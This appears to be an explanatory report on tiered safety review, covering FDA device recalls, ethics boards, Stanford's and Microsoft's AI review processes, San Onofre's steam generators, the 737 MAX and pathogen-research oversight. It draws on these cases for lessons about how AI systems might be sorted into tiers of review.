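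The FDA reviews some devices less strictly than their class suggests. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a systematic review, cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA received 342 submissions for Class III devices through the less demanding 510(k) route and cleared 228 of them. The GAO concluded that the FDA should either move these devices to a lower class or require premarket approval for them.

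### A share of recalls and a rate of recalls

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked up how devices had reached the market in the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty (71%) had come through the 510(k) route, 21 (19%) had come through premarket approval, and eight (7%) had been exempt from review. They concluded that the approval system needed reform to keep patients safe.

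The eight exempt devices are the clearest sorting errors in the study, because the FDA considered them safe enough to skip review and they turned out to have potentially lethal faults. But eight recalls could be a good or a bad record for the exempt tier, depending on how many exempt devices were on sale.

The same problem affects the 71% figure. The 510(k) route handles far more devices than premarket approval does, so it would produce most of the recalls even if each of its devices were much safer. Dubin and colleagues therefore started with every device that reached the market through either route between 2008 and 2017 and followed them all to the end of 2019:

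| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reaching the market | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious category | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Of the devices with the most serious kind of recall, 93% came through the 510(k) route, an even larger share than Zuckerman and colleagues found. But a device with premarket approval was nearly seven times as likely as a 510(k) device to have such a recall. After adjusting for how long each device had been on sale, Dubin and colleagues found it was 7.3 times as likely. For recalls of any kind, they adjusted for medical specialty as well and found it was 2.7 times as likely.

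Both results are correct because they measure different things. A regulator deciding where to look for the remaining dangerous devices needs the share, which points to the 510(k) route. A surgeon choosing an implant would learn more from the rate. Neither figure measures how many dangerous devices each route kept off the market, which matters most in deciding how strict a review should be.

### Why the strict tier looks worse

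Devices go through premarket approval because they are dangerous if they fail. A faulty pacemaker can kill its owner, while a faulty wheelchair usually does less harm, regardless of how carefully either was reviewed. Devices in this strict tier could therefore be recalled more often than others even if the review worked very well.

Of the 310 devices with premarket approval, 16 had a recall of the most serious class. If 40 would have had one had all 310 taken the lighter route, premarket approval prevented 24 of these recalls, a catch rate of 60%. The recall database would be identical if the same 16 devices would have had one on either route, in which case premarket approval prevented none.

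The database also omits successful refusals. According to the systematic review, the FDA approved 78% of the 217 original applications for premarket approval that it evaluated from 2003 to 2007, which leaves about 48 that it did not approve. Patients never used those devices, so there was nothing to recall. If ten of them were dangerous, the recall figures don't count the ten cases in which FDA review worked. The FDA also turned down about 1,300 of the 13,199 submissions for Class I and Class II devices on the 510(k) route.

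Class III devices that took the lighter 510(k) route allow a slightly fairer comparison with devices that had premarket approval, since the FDA had put both in the same risk class. In Zuckerman's study, 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices were Class III, compared with 21 recalled devices that had premarket approval. During roughly the same period, the FDA cleared 228 Class III devices through the 510(k) route and granted premarket approval to about 170 original applications. These numbers don't suggest that the stricter route made devices much safer. But many of the recalled devices may have gone on sale before 2003, and the FDA may have left the less dangerous Class III devices on the lighter route.

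Premarket approval, the strict review, may also be less demanding than it sounds. Dubin and colleagues cite an earlier study of heart and blood-vessel devices, which found that only 27% of the studies supporting premarket approval randomized patients and only 14% used any blinding. A small trial can easily miss a fault that affects one patient in a thousand. Zuckerman and colleagues thought that premarket approval might have revealed some of the dangers of the recalled 510(k) devices sooner, but according to the systematic review, the trials might have been too small to detect them.

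### What counts as one device

The comparison also depends on how researchers count modified devices. A manufacturer with premarket approval can change its device by filing a supplement, which the FDA treats as part of the original approval. A manufacturer on the 510(k) route has to file a new application for a significant change, and the database then lists the changed version as a separate device.

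Dubin and colleagues followed the FDA's practice and counted only original approvals, so a recall caused by a change introduced through a supplement counted against the original device. This happened with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead. Other researchers have found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, so one entry in the premarket column may represent dozens of versions.

In an earlier study, Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval over nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 over ten. Somberg put the chance of a most-serious recall at 0.45% for these devices and found that 510(k) devices were twice as likely to have one. Dubin and colleagues think Somberg probably counted supplements as devices. If so, much of the disagreement over which route has the higher recall rate comes from how the two studies counted devices.

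An AI regulator would face the same decision. Suppose a developer gets approval for one model and then releases 30 updates, one of which helps users write working attack code. The failure rate is 100% if the regulator counts one model and about 3% if it counts every version. The regulator should choose one counting method before comparing tiers and use it for all of them.

### What recalls leave out

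A recall is also an imperfect sign of harm. It can mean correcting a product rather than removing it from sale, and manufacturers usually start recalls voluntarily. Devices with premarket approval are more often subject to follow-up studies after approval, so their faults are more likely to be found. Faults are also more likely to be found in widely used devices than in those few hospitals buy.

Some serious problems never lead to a recall. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive device, without a recall. Laparoscopic morcellators were never formally recalled either, although doctors linked these surgical tools to the spread of potentially cancerous cells inside patients' bodies. The official recall categories can also be misleading. The FDA put the recall of DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant in its middle category, but Dubin and colleagues judge that the implant did far more damage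 to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was in the top category.

To estimate how often reviews miss hazards, researchers would need to count the hazards that reviews stopped, those that led to recalls and those that nobody reported. The FDA's recall records cover only the hazards that led to recalls.

### Using recalls to redraw the tiers

Recall records are more useful for improving the trigger. The FDA could try to prevent more serious recalls by requiring premarket approval for every device on the 510(k) route, but its strict tier would then have to handle around 90 times as many devices. Over the period Dubin's study covers, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 31. About one in 131 of the 510(k) devices had a recall of the most serious class, so a review that caught half of these problems would have to examine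 about 260 devices to prevent one such recall.

Dubin's figures for each specialty point to a much cheaper change:

| Devices on the 510(k) route | Number | Devices with a most-serious recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 1,196 | 41 (3.4%) |
| Heart and blood vessels | 3,785 | 70 (1.8%) |
| Radiology | 3,565 | 6 (0.2%) |
| Orthopaedics | 5,375 | 6 (0.1%) |

Anaesthesia devices made up 4% of devices on the 510(k) route but 19% of those with a recall of the most serious class. The rate of such recalls was about 30 times that of orthopaedic devices and not far below the 5.2% for devices with premarket approval. If stricter review again caught 50% of the devices that would otherwise be recalled, applying it to anaesthesia devices alone would prevent one such recall for about every 58 devices examined.

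This wouldn't prove that anaesthesia devices belong in the top class. The numbers of serious recalls are small, and Dubin and colleagues didn't break them down by specialty. A stricter review might also miss faults that appear only after years of use. But the figures show how a regulator can start with a rough trigger, record what goes wrong in the light tier, and move the kinds of project that fail most often to stricter review.

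Devices in the light tier can also carry quite different risks, even within one specialty. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found that 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through the 510(k) route from 2008 to 2023 had a recall. The rate was 4.1% for lasers and other energy devices and 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, although the latter group had only 41 products.

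Frontier AI developers don't release thousands of comparable models, and the worst harms may be too rare to show up in any such table. The method suits ordinary AI products much better. For example, an overseer with several years of incident reports could check whether medical chatbots fail more often than hiring tools that went through the same light review.

### Europe's earlier approvals

European patients often get new devices before American patients do. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined ten kinds of heart and blood-vessel treatment involving 27 devices newly approved in Europe. Only seven of the devices also had American authorisation, which came three to seven years later.

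That gap is a drawback of stricter review, since some patients could have benefited during those years. But time at the FDA doesn't account for all of it, because a company might need several years to complete a clinical trial or might choose to sell in Europe first. The FDA allows itself up to 180 days to review a premarket approval application, though the process generally takes longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*.

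*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that devices approved in the EU before the US have a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls. This is better evidence for strict review than the comparison between American routes, because it is less affected by differences between types of device, such as pacemakers and wheelchairs. But it isn't conclusive, because companies may first take their least proven designs to the market where approval is easier, and those designs might have caused more safety problems under any regulator.

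High-risk devices need outside approval in both places, so the difference in safety alerts can't show whether outside approval is better than internal documentation. It suggests that outside approvers can differ greatly in how much evidence they demand. In Europe, the approver is a notified body, the kind of organisation that also checks some biometric systems under the EU AI Act.

Limited access to European data also makes it hard for outsiders to check the approver's work. The scoping review quotes a private notified body that said it worked on behalf of the manufacturer and "sees the clinical data as being commercially sensitive". Gujarat's factories also paid their own auditors, but engineers could check the auditors' work by measuring the smoke again. Without the clinical data, an outsider can't tell whether a notified body missed a danger or the danger was undetectable at the time.

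### One study, many ethics boards

Researchers who experiment on people usually need permission from an ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board. American boards use three tiers. Some low-risk studies are exempt, some get an expedited review by one or a few members, and the rest go to the full board. When one study takes place at many hospitals, each hospital's board may classify it separately, and comparing their decisions tests whether reviewers apply the same trigger consistently.

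Ethics boards often disagree about which tier of review a study needs. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes how McWilliams and colleagues submitted a genetic study of cystic fibrosis to 31 American boards. Twenty-four gave it a full review, while seven considered the risk minimal and allowed an expedited one. There is a 36% chance that two of those boards, picked at random, put the study in different tiers.

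*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* found nearly the same split in an international study of children's health care, where 47 of 62 boards required approval by the full board. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences in national law. The American boards worked under the same federal rules, so their disagreement more likely came from how they judged the risk.

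Triggers for tiered AI review, such as "minimal risk" or "significant change", leave similar room for judgement. If the cystic fibrosis study had contained a hazard that only a full board would notice, seven of the 31 boards would have missed it because they chose a lighter tier of review. A developer that could choose its reviewer would also have a reason to pick one that does the same.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which boards were right. The seven may have correctly judged the study harmless and saved time, while the other 24 were too cautious. To measure missed risks, researchers would have to follow the participants and find out whether those at the seven hospitals suffered harm that a full review would have prevented, and in a low-risk study there may be no such harm.

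Repeated reviews also take time and may change nothing. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies already approved by the boards at their coordinating centres. The other boards took a median of 38.5 days to reach a final decision, and the slowest took 139 days. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 13 of 14 hospitals reviewed a standard study plan themselves, and the fourteenth accepted another board's approval. All 14 approved the study without revising the plan or the consent form.

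The 13 extra reviews may have been a waste, or the plan may have been good. Either way, the reviews took time from boards that often have little to spare. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* describes American boards as struggling with more work, more specialised studies and a growing list of duties. If several bodies must approve the same AI model, it would make sense for one to do the full review and the others to check only what differs in their own setting.

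### Stanford's review of AI proposals

Ethics boards for human research rarely consider what an AI system might do to society. Under American rules, they should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, and many AI projects have no human subjects. Stanford University therefore set up a separate Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review after its first year.

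The review is tied to grants from the university's AI funding programmes. Applicants also submit a statement, usually a page or more long, about their project's risks to society and how the team will address them. After the programme picks the proposals it wants to fund on their merits, at least two professors read each one, including one from outside the project's broad field. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry them most.

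The panel clears some proposals at that point. It asks the other teams to respond, and a panel chair works with them until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding. The programme releases the money only after the review is complete, but makes the final decision itself. This process is closest to internal approval on the ladder of review, because the panel is independent of the project team but belongs to the same university.

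The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year:

| | Proposals | Asked to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Large grants | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Seed grants | 35 | 10 (29%) |
| All | 41 | 16 (39%) |

Three of the ten seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects.

The sorting has an advantage over most of the systems described so far, because researchers don't decide whether their own project needs closer scrutiny. Two independent people read every proposal before the panel sends any to the stricter stage. That is practical with 41 short statements but would be much harder with thousands of software updates.

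The first statements also showed that internal documentation can be complete as paperwork but leave out much of what a review panel wants to know. Some researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel changed the form to require specific measures against each risk. Others wrote about the safety of participants in their experiments, which was the ordinary ethics board's job, and overlooked the effects on everyone else.

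Several projects changed after the panel's questions. One team planned AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that such a system might concentrate on the students easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, to test it with diverse groups of students, and to consult experts on educational equity.

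Another team was developing a non-invasive way to detect stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that oppressive employers or governments might use the technology for surveillance, but made only a general promise to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for more, the team agreed to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other researchers, but would do little to restrain an employer who bought a copy without the protections.

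A third project posed a similar danger but received the lighter review, in which the panel sent comments without requiring a reply. Its researchers wanted to analyse satellite and other remote images for environmental purposes, and they acknowledged that authoritarian states might use their models for mass surveillance. They argued that those states already had enough data to build their own models. The panel noted that this argument relied on an assumption about what such states would find attractive.

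Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 projects responded. Of the respondents, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked for a response. All respondents were willing to go through the review again. If the review had influenced none of the projects that didn't reply, the overall figure would be about 38%, which would still be a substantial effect for such a light process.

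These answers measure the review's influence on researchers, not its effect on safety. Researchers who had just received a grant may have felt positive about the process, and a few said they had applied partly because of it. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that some teams would have made the same changes after writing the statement alone. Nobody has compared the finished projects with similar ones that skipped the review, which would be needed to learn how many harms the panel prevented or missed.

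### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

Microsoft has one of the longest records of tiered AI review inside a company. Its staff must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could have any of three effects:

- a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to health care
- significant physical or psychological injury
- a restriction of someone's human rights

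These triggers depend on how a model is used rather than its capability. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, filed with the OECD, also lists "restricted uses", on which the company places specific limits.

Microsoft's training course *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the steps. An employee submits the case through a central tool. A local "Responsible AI Champ" gathers the facts with the company's Office of Responsible AI and checks whether an earlier decision already covers the situation. New or difficult cases go to a group of experts from across the company, and senior leaders decide the most important ones. The reviewers can impose requirements or reject a project, but they all work for Microsoft, so this is internal approval.

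The course gives the example of a police agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes, which the reviewers decided on separately. They refused to support its use on drivers during traffic stops, because mistaken matches could lead to wrongful arrests and the technology was more likely to misidentify women and minorities. They allowed trials for checking people into prison and confirming prisoners' identities inside, provided that humans kept control, staff received training and the agency came back before extending the system.

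Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) reported a refusal that closely matches the first of these. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said a police agency had wanted to run a face scan "anytime they pulled anyone over". He said the company had also turned down a deal to put face recognition on cameras throughout a capital city. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) identifies the police agency as a California department and attributes the decision to the sensitive-use review.

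These refusals are good evidence that the process can stop a sale, because Microsoft gave up business. In most of the published outcomes, though, the product went ahead with conditions. After several reviews of Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a particular person's speech, Microsoft limited who could use it and required the speaker's consent. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a check that the developers of Copilot Voice added to stop the system from drifting into a voice it doesn't offer.

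The same report covers Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's findings. The reviewers were concerned that it might invent findings or leave some out. The finished product is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. These rates may be a sign of quality, as Microsoft presents them, but they could also come from busy radiologists trusting the system too much. The rates don't measure how many errors the radiologists missed.

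The number of cases has grown quickly:

| Period | Sensitive-use cases |
|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | More than 600 reviews |
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | More than 900 submissions, including 300 in 2023 |
| 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 submissions |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 reviews |

The earlier figures come from *Governing AI* and Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and the later ones from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. In the latest year, more than 30% of cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were products Microsoft built for particular customers.

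A rising count could mean staff have become better at recognising sensitive projects, or only that Microsoft now makes many more AI products. The totals also combine projects that reviewers refused, changed substantially or passed with little comment. The trigger for review may be too wide if 400 of the latest year's 450 cases passed unchanged, but if reviewers demanded major changes in that many, similar dangers are probably common among projects that narrowly avoided review.

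The number of sensitive projects that nobody reported is the most important figure for judging missed risks. The team behind Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, recognised that its product might qualify as sensitive and submitted it early in development. Self-classification should work this way, but this example doesn't show what happened with teams that failed to recognise a danger or were under pressure to close a sale.

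Microsoft has recently made the sorting depend less on staff judgement, at least in its wider programme of generative AI reviews, which handled nearly 2,500 cases in the year to June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns requirements based on the answers. Employees can answer "Does the system take actions without asking the user?" more consistently than "Is this system high-risk?", and a reviewer can check the answer later.

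Microsoft has also added quality controls to this sorting. If those controls included random checks of projects on the lighter track, the company could estimate how many hazardous projects its questions miss and publish that estimate without revealing anything about an individual product.

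## Cases in which a project stayed on the lighter path

American nuclear inspectors already spot-check projects that plant operators have kept on a lighter track. In 2009, they checked the design of new steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California and found nothing wrong. Less than three years later, one of the generators leaked, and the plant never restarted. Official investigators have studied that failure, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and the federal review of research on enhanced viruses. In all three cases, a stricter tier existed, and the organisation doing or funding the work helped decide whether it applied.

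### A rule that lets operators proceed

A US nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its safety analysis report describes the equipment and the calculations that show the plant is safe. Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets an operator change the plant without asking the NRC first, unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria.

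Seven of the criteria concern the effects of the change, such as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident, or the possibility of a new kind of accident. The eighth requires an operator to get approval before replacing a calculation method described in the safety report, unless the NRC has already approved the new method "for the intended application".

If none of this applies, the operator records its reasons, makes the change, and sends the NRC a brief description within two years. If any of it applies, the operator must get external approval in the form of a licence amendment. According to the NRC (1997), the operator determines whether a change needs an amendment, so operators classify their own changes under a detailed written rule.

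Operators screen about 475 changes per reactor under the rule each year and put about five through a full evaluation against the eight criteria, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014). That comes to roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year nationwide.

### New steam generators at San Onofre

Steam generators are large heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. San Onofre's were wearing out, so its operator, Southern California Edison, ordered four replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004. The whole project was expected to cost about $680 million.

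In 2006, Edison told the NRC that it would make the replacement under section 50.59. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, weighed 23.6 tons more, and held the tubes in place with a redesigned set of bars. Edison's screening found only three issues that needed a full evaluation, and all three were changes in calculation methods. It therefore marked the seven criteria about physical effects "N/A", answered "no" to the eighth, and concluded that it didn't need an amendment.

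The NRC did have to approve a few related changes, but it never formally approved the design of the generators. The changes listed in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) were new rules for inspecting and repairing the tubes and a new figure for peak pressure in the containment building after an accident.

On 31 January 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in one of Unit 3's generators leaked and the operators shut the reactor down. Tubes had been vibrating so strongly that they rubbed against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. The estimated radiation dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, against a yearly limit of 100. Edison spent more than a year trying to restart Unit 2, then announced in June 2013 that both reactors would close permanently.

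### What the inspector general found

The NRC checks a sample of each plant's section 50.59 decisions every three years. In 2009, its inspectors looked at 23 of them at San Onofre. At the national average rate, the plant's two reactors would have produced nearly 2,900 screenings and evaluations in three years, so the sample would be less than 1% of the total. But the inspectors chose the sample deliberately instead of at random, and they included the decision on the Unit 2 steam generators.

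They still missed the problems in the paperwork. The inspector who handled the generators had joined the NRC straight from college and was doing roughly his second inspection of this kind. He recalled spending two or three days on the file. When the inspector general's staff later compared the file with the plant's safety report, they found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that Edison's screening didn't mention. Two NRC specialists who reread the file at the inspector general's request found unsupported claims, and one said he would have told Edison in 2009 that its documentation was inadequate.

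The inspector general found that the NRC had missed an opportunity and had no assurance that its 2009 conclusion was right, but did not find that Edison had needed an amendment. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he couldn't tell whether Edison had needed one, because the records had gaps.

One of those gaps made the trigger less sensitive. The fault lay in the flow of steam and water around the tubes, and Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the flow's speed. Changing a method described in the safety report can require approval, but San Onofre's report had never described the method for calculating this flow in the original generators. An NRC inspector explained that Edison therefore couldn't have departed from it: "So legally, by 50.59, they don't meet that criteria."

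The NRC might have noticed earlier that the baseline was incomplete. Operators must update their safety reports regularly, and NRC managers are supposed to review each update within 90 days. In the two branches the inspector general examined, managers had done so for only five of the 21 latest updates. Two managers described the reviews as low priority.

### Would a full review have caught the fault?

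NRC officials disagreed about whether a licence review would have caught the problem. The regional administrator at the time of the leak called the generators "basically unlicensable". He thought reviewers would have questioned a design limit that allowed the mixture around the tubes to be 95% steam by volume, when no other plant exceeded 90%. His former deputy also believed the NRC would have rejected the design. But the deputy's successor doubted that a review would have found an error inside Mitsubishi's model, because the NRC might have accepted the model's output. The acting head of the reactor office didn't think a review would have caught the problem, and another senior official said only that it could have.

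Mitsubishi gave a technical reason for doubt in its *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear identified in the Unit 2*. Tubes in a steam generator can vibrate in two directions. Designers guarded against vibration in one direction and assumed this would prevent it in the other, an assumption that Japanese engineering guidance supported. At San Onofre, the tubes vibrated in the second direction without vibrating in the first. Mitsubishi argued that even a better flow model would not have led its engineers to guard against this. The company had an obvious interest in showing that nobody could have foreseen the failure, but NRC officials interviewed by the inspector general also described the problem as new to the industry.

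A reviewer might still have prevented the failure without predicting the vibration, by objecting to the unusually high steam content for a different reason. High steam content made the vibration more likely because steam damps the tubes' movement less than water does. Mitsubishi and Edison's design team had considered ways to reduce the steam content, such as a larger channel for returning water, but rejected them all as having unacceptable drawbacks. One drawback was that the changes might make the design harder to justify under section 50.59.

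If the wish to avoid an amendment influenced the design, the lighter path may have contributed to the fault as well as letting it through. Edison denied rejecting changes simply to avoid an amendment, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013), and Mitsubishi listed the amendment as only one of several difficulties. The evidence therefore suggests a real chance that full review would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't show that it probably would have.

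### The NRC's defence of its rule

Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule was still adequate, even for large and complex replacements. They argued that section 50.59 determines only whether the NRC must approve a change. An operator is supposed to verify the design beforehand, under separate quality rules, and the NRC cited Edison for failing to do that. On this view, the inspector general's criticisms had little to do with the cause of the leak. The NRC still planned more training for inspectors and clearer guidance for operators.

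In October 2015, the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* rejected a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. The NRC held that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule and that ordering an amendment would be pointless because the plant was closed. It also decided against further work that might have settled whether a complete file would have shown a need for approval.

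The officials making these judgements were not fully independent. Dapas ran the regional office that had carried out the 2009 inspection, and Dean, who signed the 2015 decision, headed the office responsible for licence amendments. They may well have been right about the law, but a rule can be applied correctly and still put the wrong projects in the lighter tier. The criteria in Section 50.59 do not include a change's size or complexity. A later audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended stronger oversight of how operators apply the rule, and the agency's managers agreed.

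### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

An airliner can't enter service without a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the 737 MAX always needed external approval. The lighter path within that process was review by Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who check much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. They answer to the FAA for these checks, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

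The aircraft also benefited from being based on an older design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the MAX as the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. A derivative gets an amended certificate, and the review concentrates on what has changed. The manufacturer's account of what is new therefore strongly influences how closely the FAA looks.

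One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. House investigators later published notes from a 2013 meeting in which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the tail. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training light because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

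Boeing originally designed MCAS to work at high speed and move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about the change. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

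MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar crash in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 killed 157 people.

Some people at Boeing knew about parts of the danger. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found an authorized representative had raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation but didn't pass them to the FAA. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. These facts could have persuaded the FAA to do more of the review itself.

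The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the committee's five main factors, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but a later, nonpartisan audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) also found failings at the FAA. The transportation secretary and members of Congress had requested the audit of the certification. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the auditors concluded Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

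### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but tried to correct the weaknesses the crashes had exposed. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that can operate flight controls without a pilot's command, and update that information when the design changes. For critical features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it may delegate the related findings. The law also requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and it penalises managers who interfere with their work.

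The disclosure duty probably matters most for tiering. It legally requires manufacturers to describe a system like MCAS in full, and it reopens the question of how much review the system needs when it becomes more powerful. But the duty still depends on the manufacturer to recognise and report the change, and the penalties help only if someone eventually discovers a failure to do so.

Taking work back from the manufacturer doesn't guarantee independence either. While deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, the FAA ran its own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

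### Research on enhanced pathogens

In 2011, two research teams made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Such research can reveal which natural viruses are most threatening, but an accident or theft could start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause and introduced a stricter tier of review.

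Under the new framework, a funding agency first judged a proposal's scientific merit. If the agency wanted to fund work that it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a panel at the department. The panel weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, and the agency made the final decision. The agency was usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which belongs to the same department, so the top tier was closer to internal approval than to a decision by an independent regulator.

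By early 2023, the panel had reviewed only three projects. That might have been the right number, since few laboratories do this work and the framework excluded activities such as vaccine production and disease surveillance. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in January 2023 that the department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so two agencies, or two officials at the same agency, could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal. The GAO recommended a clear standard and more public information about how the panel worked.

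The best-documented decision not to refer a project concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. The department's inspector general, also reporting in January 2023, found that NIH had kept the project out of the stricter tier because it didn't expect the work to produce an enhanced pathogen. NIH did require EcoHealth to stop the experiment and tell NIH immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

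This was a sensible way to reopen a decision that relied on a prediction, but oversight failed in practice. NIH did not conclude that an experiment had passed the limit until it received a progress report nearly two years late, and it had not followed up on the missing report. EcoHealth disputed that it had broken the condition. The case does not show that the research caused an outbreak, and NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus behind COVID-19 to have become it.

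In May 2024, the White House published a policy that addressed part of the GAO's criticism. It defined a "reasonably anticipated" result as one that relevant experts would expect with more than a trivial likelihood, even if they weren't confident of it. Researchers would make the first assessment, their institutions would check it, and the funding agency would check it again. The most dangerous category would still go to department-level review. This gave a proposal more chances to reach the strict tier, although each check would start from the researcher's own description.

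The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the early September deadline. Until a replacement exists, a pause like this removes the choice between tiers for any project considered dangerous, but someone still has to decide which projects are dangerous.

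### Who judged, what they lacked, and what reopened the decision

| | San Onofre | 737 MAX | Pathogen research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the trigger | The operator | The FAA, relying on Boeing's account | The funding agency |
| What was missing | The original flow calculation, and a correct estimate of the new flow | The extent of the 2016 change to MCAS, and Boeing's internal warnings | A standard for "reasonably anticipated", and timely results |
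| What should have reopened the decision | Changes in how Mitsubishi built Unit 3's generators | The stronger version of MCAS | Faster virus growth |
| What happened | The leak reopened it | The second crash grounded the aircraft | A late report revealed the growth |

In each case, the party that decided whether the project met the trigger, or that supplied the facts, wanted the work to go ahead. The same is true of AI companies that decide whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold. A neutral judge would have helped more in some cases than in others. At San Onofre, the NRC applied the same rule after the failure and agreed with Edison, so an outside decision might have changed nothing. A fixed trigger, such as requiring approval for every replacement of a major reactor component, would have worked better there. The former regional administrator suggested something similar.

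That trigger would have taken little work to administer. From 1989 to 2014, 53 plants replaced their steam generators under section 50.59, an average of about two a year, compared with 49,000 screenings and evaluations. For the MAX, a fixed trigger would have helped only if it had covered software that can move the controls by itself, because MCAS looked like a small addition to an old aircraft. With pathogens, even an honest and well-informed judge has to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done, so a good stopping condition matters more than the initial classification.

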